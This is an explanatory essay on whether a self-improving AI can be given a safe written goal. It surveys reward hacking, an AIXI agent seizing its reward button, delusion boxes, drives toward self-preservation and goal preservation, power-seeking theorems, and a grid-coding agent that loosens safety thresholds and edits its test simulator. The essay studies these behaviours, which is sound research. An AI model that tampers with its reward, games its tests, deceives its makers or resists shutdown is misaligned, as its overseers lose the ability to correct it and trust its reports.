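# Can a Self-Improving AI Be Given a Written Goal That Is Not Catastrophic?

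## The claim, its two halves, and the terms it uses

A self-improving AI is a system that rewrites its own program, or builds successors, to become more capable. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good added the proviso that the first such machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes this proviso in its history of the field.

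One way to keep a self-improving AI under control might be to give it a precisely written goal. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write one that isn't catastrophic. "Catastrophic" here means far worse than leaving the AI switched off. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future would count.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of the pessimistic case, the physicist Tegmark (2014) wrote that nobody had yet identified a final goal for the universe that "appears both definable and desirable". He argued that words such as "happy" and "meaningful" come out of human evolution and may have no rigorous definition. Physical quantities such as entropy, or the computing capacity of the universe, do have rigorous definitions, which would remain valid however much the machine's understanding grew. But there is no reason to expect people to exist in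 a world that maximizes such a quantity. Tegmark argued that humans are a historical accident and not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve it better without them.

### Goal functions, maximisers and proxies

A goal function is an exact rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Economists call it a "utility function", and machine-learning researchers call it a "reward" or "objective". X stands for a goal function whose content is left open. A maximiser is a system that picks whichever action it expects to score highest on its goal function.

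The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that works on AI safety. Its *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk by its executive director, borrows a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The goal function Mickey gives the broom assigns 1 to any outcome with a full cauldron and 0 to any outcome with an empty one. The broom cannot be certain what an action will lead to, so it ranks actions by their expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Suppose it can choose from three actions with the following (invented) probabilities.

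| Action | Outcome | Expected score on Mickey's function | Expected score if a flood counts −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Cauldron empty, floor dry | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the cauldron and stop | Cauldron full with probability 0.99, floor dry | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Keep fetching water | Cauldron full with probability 0.999, workshop flooded | 0.999 | −9.001 |

The broom keeps fetching water for a gain of 0.009. A maximiser with spare buckets can nearly always find some way to make success slightly more likely, even when its goal looks as modest as Mickey's, with one cauldron and a top score of 1.

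The last column comes closer to the true goal, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down, but it is still far from complete. MIRI's list of what Mickey cares about includes a penalty of a million for a death, a small bonus if the scene is funny, and "a whole lot more". Because nobody can finish the list, designers use a proxy, a goal function that stands in for the true goal. Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) retell a well-known case in which developers rewarded a system for the points it collected in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race.

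Mickey could have foreseen the flood with an outcome test, in which people predict or display what a goal or plan would bring about and accept or reject it before anything happens. If Mickey saw the third row of the table, he would reject it, add the penalty for flooding, and find that the broom now fills the cauldron and stops.

Now suppose the broom becomes more capable and gains a fourth action, barring the workshop door against anyone who might tip the cauldron over. This leaves the floor dry and raises the probability of success to 0.995, so the corrected function ranks it above the action that scored 0.99. Mickey tested the function on only the first three actions, so he had no test result for this one.

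### Two halves and a rival

The pessimistic claim has two halves. The first is that every goal anyone can formalise today would end in catastrophe if an ever more capable system maximised it. The second is that finding a safe goal is a hard, unsolved problem. Writers often assert both together. *AI risk*, a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, does so in consecutive bullet points, though it says "most" goals become dangerous, not every goal.

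That difference matters because a single counterexample refutes "every" but not "most". The first half of the claim could also be false while the second is true, if one of the formulas people could write today is safe but nobody knows how to pick it out. The reverse would be true if all the present candidates fail but a year of ordinary work would produce a good one.

Taken literally, the first half of the claim is too strong. *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017) grants that a superintelligence whose sole goal was to destroy itself would simply do so. The claim is therefore worth debating only for goals that would make the system useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents its newest version. The paper calls an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Such objectives are attractive because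 a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But because they don't score actions, they also leave the system free to reach the outcome by any means, including extreme ones. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will use catastrophic means to pursue virtually any fixed objective of this kind.

On the rival view, nobody has to get X right at the first attempt, because designers can write a candidate, look at what it would bring about, reject it if the result is bad, and try again. The record so far rather favours this view. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the problem by modifying the objective. Bales and colleagues discuss a related objection, which they associate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, that people control the form of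 these systems because they create them, and that no company profits from a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky also suggested, in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), that a machine able to predict the results of actions could report those results instead of acting.

Tegmark describes a bolder version of trial and error. If designers could build a "corrigible" AI, one that did not care whether they shut it down and changed its goals, they could let it become superintelligent, try out a goal for a while, then power it down and adjust the goal. The system acts on the world during the trial, so this is not an outcome test in the sense above. The method also depends entirely on the shutdown working.

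Pessimists reply that tests cover the wrong cases. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, hold that even extensive testing is insufficient without a formal understanding of why the system should behave well outside the test. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That solution would never have appeared in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. The experiment illustrates well how a prediction can miss what matters, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe because the experimenters noticed the trick and it did no harm.

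*AI risk* raises a different worry, that a dangerous AI would have a motive to seem safe in any controlled setting. This is a strong reason to doubt trial runs. It is a weaker objection to having people examine predictions from a separate tool they have reason to trust, so much depends on whether such a tool is available.

### Why greater capability might not help

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues against relying on a system's intelligence to make it reject a silly goal, such as filling cauldrons at all costs. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system could apply that skill to computing digits of pi as well as to more worthwhile goals. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system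 may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence than this, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting in this way. That seems enough to show that capability does not guarantee good goals. The thesis does not cover how often the two would go together.

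The second supporting idea concerns instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) names several, including self-protection and acquiring resources. Omohundro's usual example, given in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and more matter and energy would let it play more and better. Bostrom says, more carefully, that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A goal that doesn't mention people can therefore still bring the system into conflict with them, because they control resources it could use and can switch it off.

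Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) rejects the chess example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its makers defined, so the program cannot pursue that goal through strategies in the outside world. This is true of a program that searches over legal moves, but Omohundro's robot chooses among actions in the physical world, and the claim about X concerns systems like the robot. Other critics assess the proposed instrumental goals one by one. Bales and colleagues cite Dmitri Gallow, who finds some of them plausible and others not, and Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could lose control over its successor's goals.

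Omohundro's list also includes preserving the goal itself, which bears directly on trial and error. A maximiser judges a proposed change to its goal function by the function it has now. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers as well. The robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. The same reasoning applies when the system rewrites itself, so a mistake in the first version may be permanent. Bostrom notes that an agent might still change its goals to make its promises credible to others, or drop a part that takes too many resources to store. There are also formal results on when a self-rewriting system keeps its goal.

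Tegmark doubts that goals would last, because people often outgrow theirs and a better understanding of the world can make a goal meaningless. For example, an AI with the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven might establish that there are no souls. If he is right, early mistakes may not be permanent, but this does little to help the rival view, because X would have passed the outcome test and the system would by then be pursuing something else.

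The last supporting idea is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks what people want stops tracking it when it is optimised hard enough. Part of the reason is statistical. An option's proxy score can be treated as its true worth plus an error. The error is usually small for an option picked at random, but a search through millions of options for the highest score favours large errors as well as great worth. Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the result depends on whether worth or error has the more extreme values. If exceptional worth is more common than exceptional error, further search keeps helping. As errors become relatively more extreme, further search first stops helping and then does harm. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this is a judgement about how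 the errors are distributed, and the theorems behind it cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody can check the judgement directly, because the true goal is not written down anywhere to compare with the proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarising the wider literature, reports the common finding that the gap between the proxy and the true goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the intentions of the system that exploits it.

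### Three questions that run together

People arguing over X often mix up three questions: whether anyone can write a safe X, whether people could tell that it was safe, and whether they could make a system pursue it.

Soares and Fallenstein treat specifying a beneficial goal, building an agent that reliably pursues the goal it has, and getting it to accept correction as separate challenges. They call writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. Maier and colleagues make a similar distinction in machine learning. A developer may choose the wrong objective, and training may also fail to produce a model that satisfies the objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation stops early. Bales and colleagues describe an example of the second kind of failure, in which researchers trained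 a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

An answer to one question does not settle the others. A safe formula is of little use to people who cannot get a system to follow it, and a reliable way of making systems follow formulas makes a bad formula more dangerous. However, being able to recognise a safe formula would help people write one, which favours the rival view. If people had an outcome test they could fully trust, they could test many candidates and would need only one to pass.

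The claim about X treats the third question as settled because it rests on the large assumption that the system maximises exactly what somebody wrote. Burden et al. point out that humans do not obviously maximise any function, so a capable AI may not have to either. The proposals that come next mostly rest on the same assumption, and they mainly address whether a safe X can be written and whether people could recognise one.

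There are three questions to ask of each proposal. The first is what exactly the system would maximise, as distinct from what its designers hoped for. The second is what people would see if they tested the goal beforehand, and whether that would include the bad outcome, if there is one. The third, which came up in the example of the barred workshop door, is whether the system, as it becomes more capable, could take actions that score higher than anything the test covered.

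## Simple goals written out in full: reward, compression and happiness

The most exactly written goal in this debate belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, where reward is a number that arrives at its input along with everything else it perceives. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the simplest version of the agent in one line. In slightly shorter notation, with the weight $W$ written out separately, the definition is:

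$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\,W,\qquad W=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_k$, $a_k^{*}$ | An action open to the agent in cycle $k$, and the one it chooses |
| $e_k$ | What the agent perceives next: an observation (a camera image, for example) and a reward $r_k$ |
| $a_{1:m}$, $e_{1:m}$ | All the actions and all the perceptions from the first cycle to the last |
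| $m$ | The last cycle of the agent's lifetime |
| $q$ | A program that could be producing everything the agent perceives, in other words a hypothesis about the world |
| $U$ | A universal computer, which runs $q$ on the agent's actions |
| $\ell(q)$ | The length of $q$ in bits, so the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit |
| $W$ | The combined weight of all the hypotheses that fit |

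The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program that fits both the agent's history and a given possible future, with simpler programs weighted more heavily. The square bracket totals the rewards in that future. The alternating maxima and sums run up to cycle $m$, where each maximum selects the agent's best action and each sum averages over the world's possible responses. The first action of the best plan is $a_k^{*}$.

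No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it involves every possible program. Hutter reports that a scaled-down approximation learned tic-tac-toe and Pacman without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of machine intelligence, since no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. AIXI therefore gives a fair picture of what maximising reward would amount to at the limit of capability.

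### Seizing the reward channel

The formula has no symbol for the task. Suppose a teacher presses a reward button whenever a robot running AIXI has cleaned the floor. One hypothesis is that reward comes from clean floors, and another is that it comes from the button. Both fit everything the robot has seen as long as the teacher presses the button only for clean floors. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) adds that no observation can refute the idea that the teacher was satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. A capable robot could also test the hypotheses by pressing the button while the floor is dirty. Once it gives the button hypothesis enough weight, its best plan is to take control of the button, because that yields the maximum reward in every cycle.

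Whether seizing the reward button is worth attempting depends on how capable the robot is. Suppose cleaning earns a reward of 0.8 per cycle and 1,000 cycles remain, for a total of 800. Seizing the button takes 50 cycles without reward, then gives 1 per cycle for the remaining 950. If the attempt fails, the owners switch the robot off and it earns nothing. A robot with a 50 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of 475 from trying, so it keeps cleaning. A robot with a 95 per cent chance has an expected reward of 902.5, so it tries to seize the button. Both robots have the same goal, but trials of the weaker one would not have revealed the problem.

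Hutter asked whether an AIXI robot let loose in society would "take drugs", meaning hack its own reward system. He answered "likely no", because the habit would kill it and so reduce its long-term reward. His earlier *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares this to the way most people avoid hard drugs. But he also warned there that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, and he thought this would be true of any successful AI.

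Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the drug question with a device they call the delusion box. Everything the agent perceives passes through the box on its way in, and the agent can program the box to replace any of it. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the box, if it exists, can deliver a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The first quantity is larger once

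$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.8, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 83 per cent sure the box exists. An agent that has explored its surroundings thoroughly could easily be that sure.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and alter the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the original agent is a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0, they argue that the best possible reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to keep its code intact. It also keeps receiving accurate information about the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward. They describe these results as "statements" and "arguments", not theorems, and the case is very simple. But the results undermine Hutter's reason for optimism, because if the danger of death is the only thing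 wrong with hacking the reward, the agent should hack the reward and remove the danger.

Hutter's view seems to have changed. In an article in The Decoder, he and Cohen wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

Testers could have caught the problem by asking which plan would score highest, but not by running a weak agent, which would show only what a weak agent does. People did find the flaw by asking that question, without building anything. Hutter put manipulation on his list of questions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel (Dixon-Luinenburg 2020). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says that companies can detect an obviously broken feedback loop in an advertising system during testing, or replace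 the system when revenue falls, but that the problem is likely to get worse with agents that act over longer periods.

### Compression

Ring and Orseau tried the delusion box on three other agents. One has a goal it can recognise from its observations, so it uses the box to show itself the observations that meet the goal. Another scores a point for each correct prediction, so it uses the box to feed itself predictable observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, because it scores by ruling out hypotheses about the world and can't do that with observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. It does behave as its formula requires, but the formula doesn't mention people, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid taking a city apart, which would be very informative.

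Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a goal in a similar spirit. According to Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum*, he told the 2009 Singularity Summit that the best and most moral goal function for an AI was the gain in compression of its sensory data over time. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which the data can be rebuilt. The AI scores one point for each bit by which it shortens its description of what it has sensed. It gains almost nothing from a blank wall, whose description is already short, and nothing from television static, which has no shorter description. It scores well on data that look disorderly until it finds a pattern. Tables of planetary positions, for example, shrink a great deal once somebody discovers the law of gravitation. Schmidhuber expected the goal to lead to science and works of art.

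Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI could score much better by building a device that picks a random secret key, uses it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key. Suppose the stream is a billion zeros and the key is 256 bits long. Before the AI learns the key, it needs about a billion bits to record what it has seen. Afterwards it needs only the key, the rules of the cipher and the words "a billion zeros". This saves nearly a billion bits, and the device can start again at once with a new key, so the AI gains much faster than it could by discovering laws of nature such as gravitation.

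The trick works only if the AI has limited computing time. Hutter remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that decryption is easy for AIXI, because a short program can describe even an impractically slow search for the answer. A compressor with unlimited time would also find the short description before the device revealed the key, so it would gain nothing from the reveal. Real machines always have limited time, so the trick works for them as long as the device uses a cipher they cannot break. A more capable AI would need a stronger cipher, but it would also be better able to build more devices.

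This case gives the rival view some support, since one question from the audience was enough to expose the flaw. It also shows that finding such a flaw depends heavily on who checks the goal. Yudkowsky argues that people searching for high-scoring options tend to look among normal and attractive ones, so "do art and science" came to mind and the encryption device did not. He thinks forbidding encryption would not help much, because the next-best plan is often very similar to the forbidden one. For instance, the device could produce a random-looking stream from a short hidden seed and then reveal the seed.

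### Pleasure and satisfied desires

Reward and compression both score what reaches the machine's input, so a machine can raise either score by arranging its own input. The obvious remedy is a goal about the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one way to pursue such a goal, in which the designers build a scoring rule into the agent and the agent uses its current rule to score each plan's expected outcome. A plan to tamper with the rule then scores badly, because the current rule gives no credit for tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a similar design, in which the goal function applies to the agent's model of its environment, and notes that this model must be accurate. Both designs still require someone to write the scoring rule or goal function.

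Moral philosophy is a natural place to look for a goal that is not catastrophic. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) asks readers to imagine an unstoppable, enormously powerful genie that takes every instruction literally and will enforce for ever whatever moral principles they give it. Muehlhauser and Helm set reward-maximisers aside and consider a machine whose goal function scores states of the world. The table gives their main examples.

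| Goal as written | What its supporters have in mind | What could score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Most human pleasure, defined by the brain activity that makes a sensation pleasant | Happy lives | Surgery or drugs that make one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground, maximally pleasant |
| Most pleasure, defined as any reward signal in a brain or a computer | Happiness for every kind of mind | Trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its signal up to the highest number it can |
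| Least human suffering | Relief from misery | Painlessly killing everyone |
| Most satisfied human desires | A world that gives people what they want | Rewiring people to desire only what is easy to supply |

The last row may seem the least obvious. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why rewiring people would satisfy their preferences better than building a utopia would. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy all of them, and different people's preferences conflict, so satisfying one person can mean frustrating another. Rewiring everyone to want to lie on the ground would remove both problems.

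Bill Hibbard wrote his proposal for a machine, unlike the philosophers behind most of these theories. In 2001 he suggested that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and should use that happiness to reinforce its own behaviour. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard concedes that this might cause the AI to alter people so that they express more happiness.

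Almost anyone shown the right-hand column would reject it, so an outcome test works well in this case. People have to judge the outcome before it happens, though, because the rewired people would presumably approve of it. The verdict can also depend on who sits on the panel. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom considers what to do if pleasure is all that matters morally. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests converting almost the whole accessible universe into matter that experiences as much pleasure as possible, and keeping something like the Milky Way for people.

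Muehlhauser and Helm say that they cannot show that every moral theory fails. They list more than a dozen that they leave unexamined, including rule utilitarianism, contractarian theories and several versions of Kant's ethics, and invite readers to try these themselves. But they argue that adding rules won't fix a bad goal. A machine could get around a rule outside its goal, and a rule inside the goal, such as "do not harm humans", needs a definition of harm. If harm means pain in the nervous system, the problems in the table return.

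### From unintended to catastrophic

Killing everyone is a catastrophe in itself, and so, on most views, is rewiring everyone. But a machine that pursues reward by holding down its own button, or compression by filling a warehouse with encryption devices, might be merely useless.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that a machine would not stop after seizing control of its reward, because it could collect more by surviving for a very long time or by running many fast copies of itself. People might try to interfere, and killing them could take fewer resources than containing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the machine would need electricity and spare parts indefinitely, which could mean controlling much of the economy.

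Parts of this story are open to doubt. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a reward-maximiser might never become superintelligent, since an agent that doesn't model itself can't protect or improve its own hardware. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that whether AIXI tries to survive depends on the range of its rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change what a maximiser does, but here it does, because a dead agent gets zero from then on. AIXI tries to survive if rewards run from 0 to 1, where zero is the worst score, and seeks death if they run from −1 to 0, where zero is the best. Self-preservation is therefore not inevitable, though a machine that seeks death would be of little use.

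Several researchers have tried to prove a more general result. The best known is a pair of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. One illustration is an agent that can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and stay in any of three places. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four final states, one each, in 24 ways. The off state gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 a patient agent enters the room.

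Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out the general version. The world is a finite set of states, each with a reward, and a policy tells the agent which action to take in each state. The power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy starting from $s$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from $s$ include a relabelled copy of those available from $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much power as $s'$ for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you start with any beliefs about the rewards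 and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions give $s$ more power as give $s'$ more. Their second theorem extends this, under an extra condition, to which action is likely to be optimal. Because the off state leads only to itself, optimal policies tend to avoid it.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their theorems do not prove this conjecture, and Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that removing people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

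He also objects to counting reward functions that no designer would choose. An agent that meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Shuffling the true moral values of these four actions usually gives some other action a higher value than helping, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent agent to attack her.

His neatest example, Dreamland, replaces the off state with a large network of connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If ten such states replace the single off state in the example above, Dreamland contains the best state in ten cases out of 13. By the same theorem, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states isn't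 what matters, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis. If they accept the result instead, adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger.

Thorstad seems right that the theorems lend little support to the claim that every goal ends in catastrophe. They concern "most" reward functions, in a technical sense of the word, while X is one particular reward function. A particular goal can be examined directly, and an older, simpler result is more useful for that. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions and showed that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources whenever it can use them to score more elsewhere. If the agent does have preferences about the region, but they are worth at most $c$, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere is greater than $c$.

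Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. He compares it to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning, and he points out that designers could give the region where people live a large weight. The result fits reward and compression closely, because neither goal has a term for people and both scores generally rise with more running time or hardware. It assumes that the system gains more from the resources than it loses by taking them, which is true only of a very capable system. If designers did add a large weight, they would still have to specify which states of the human region score well, and that brings back the difficulties with pleasure and desire.

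### Would a superintelligence pursue a stupid goal?

Thorstad also objects, as others had before him, that arguments of this kind describe a machine wise enough to defeat humanity but unable to see why it shouldn't. Richard Loosemore made this objection in 2014 to the story of an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine that clever would know its makers never meant this, and would treat the conflict as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly doubts that a machine could be superintelligent while lacking basic common sense.

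Müller and Cannon illustrate their case for ethical reflection with a superintelligent system whose goal is to win at Go. As Häggström reports their argument, the usual account is that the system can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also work out that killing all humans is bad, or wonder whether winning at Go is worth so much. Allowing it some of these thoughts but not others seems arbitrary.

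Häggström replies that the system can have all of these thoughts but, like Omohundro's chess robot, would judge any new goal by the one it already has, so it would nearly always stay with Go. The thought that killing everyone is bad would not change this. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the thought may be false. If it means "causing suffering", the system can agree and kill everyone anyway, because suffering has no effect on its score. Häggström allows exceptions when another party intervenes. For example, a machine that maximises paperclips would change its goal if a stronger AI offered to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return, and threatened otherwise to destroy the machine and every paperclip in reach.

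He also says that his reply would fail only if objective moral truths existed, intelligent agents could discover them, and the discovery compelled those agents to act accordingly. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he admits that his argument is slightly circular because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him an intermediate position, in which reflection leads a system's goals towards one of a limited number of end points. Designers would then have to start the system near a good one. Even if all three conditions held, humanity might not be saved, because the true morality could favour Bostrom's pleasure-filled matter.

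Häggström's reply seems correct for a maximiser. Knowing what its makers meant helps the system predict them, and perhaps deceive them, but does not change what it maximises. Thorstad notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so a lack of understanding is probably not the main obstacle. Loosemore's objection is stronger against the assumption that future systems will maximise a written formula at all, an assumption Burden et al. also questioned.

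## How much information a safe goal would need: the power-grid coding agent

Reward, compression and pleasure are dangerous goals because they leave out nearly everything else that people care about. A designer could try to add what is missing. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues work out how much information about people's wants a goal would need before a very capable system could safely maximise it. They conclude that the amount is prohibitive, whether the designer writes the goal as code or a machine learns it from data.

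The paper's example is a coding agent that develops and maintains the software running an electricity grid. Here, an outcome is everything the agent will observe, including the engineers' requests, incoming data, and logs from tests and daily use. The utility company scores each outcome on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk.

Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that the code still passes the simulation tests. These changes earn the agent an excellent score but put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

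Marklund and colleagues compare this to recent reports of coding agents that modified the unit tests used to grade them. The simulation, a kind of outcome test, failed because the agent could rewrite it. The company could move the simulator to a machine the agent can't reach and add a penalty for loosened thresholds. Marklund and colleagues accept that such patches typically work, but argue that there are too many possible failures for anyone to list and exclude in advance.

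### What counts as a catastrophe

To prove results about catastrophes, Marklund and colleagues give every outcome a true reward between −1 and 1 and compare two kinds of ignorance.

An agent may know nothing about the world or what its designer wants. The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings, which will probably fall over and lie there. A coding agent that makes random edits also does little harm, because getting a change accepted takes some skill. The best expected reward such an agent can get is called the "contemporary value", and it roughly matches how things stand without the AI.

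Alternatively, an agent may know everything about the world but maximise a goal unrelated to what anyone wants. Suppose the robot is superintelligent and its goal comes from a random neural network that turns camera images into scores. It would do whatever produced high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from maximising an unrelated goal. The paper assumes this is close to zero and that the contemporary value is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two values.

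This definition assumes much of the pessimistic case. If a superintelligent machine with a random goal turned out to be harmless, the two values would be close together, leaving no room for a threshold between them. The same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, have since changed the definition. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they call the older approach problematic because it relies on facts about the environment that are not obvious, namely what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

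Their replacement compares the agent's performance $V$ with a baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, which is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, which is how good the world would be if its history had nothing to do with what people want. Formally, that history comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description, independently of the true goal. Performance is "η-catastrophic" if

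$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

The number η, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the benefit of past and future human effort the agent has undone. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly below the baseline, so it is η-catastrophic only for a tiny η.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one spot that people want to be near and another they want to avoid. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from people having already moved close to the good spot and 3.7 from the progress they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieved a value of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

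They also discuss Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. In a world of a billion cells and 440 kinds of block, a Python expression of 12 symbols can describe a completely random arrangement, which is very unlikely to contain a city, let alone the one the designer wanted. They argue informally that no other description of 12 symbols or fewer would do better. The ideal city could have the shortest description of all in a specially invented programming language, but they regard such languages as pathological.

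### The theorem

The theorem in the earlier paper concerns the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true goal $r^*$, written $I(r^*;\hat r)$. If the designer conveys the goal in a message of fixed length, the message must contain at least this many bits. It could be a program, or a file of human judgements from which a neural network learns the proxy. Theorem 1 says that if a fully informed agent maximising the proxy is to reach the safety threshold $V$, then

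$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(e)\big),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \mathrm{KL}=V\log_2\frac{V}{e}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-e}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $V$ | The safety threshold |
| $e$ | The near-zero baseline: the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that an unrelated goal produces |
| $p$ | The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the worlds the designer thinks possible, for the outcome where this chance is greatest |
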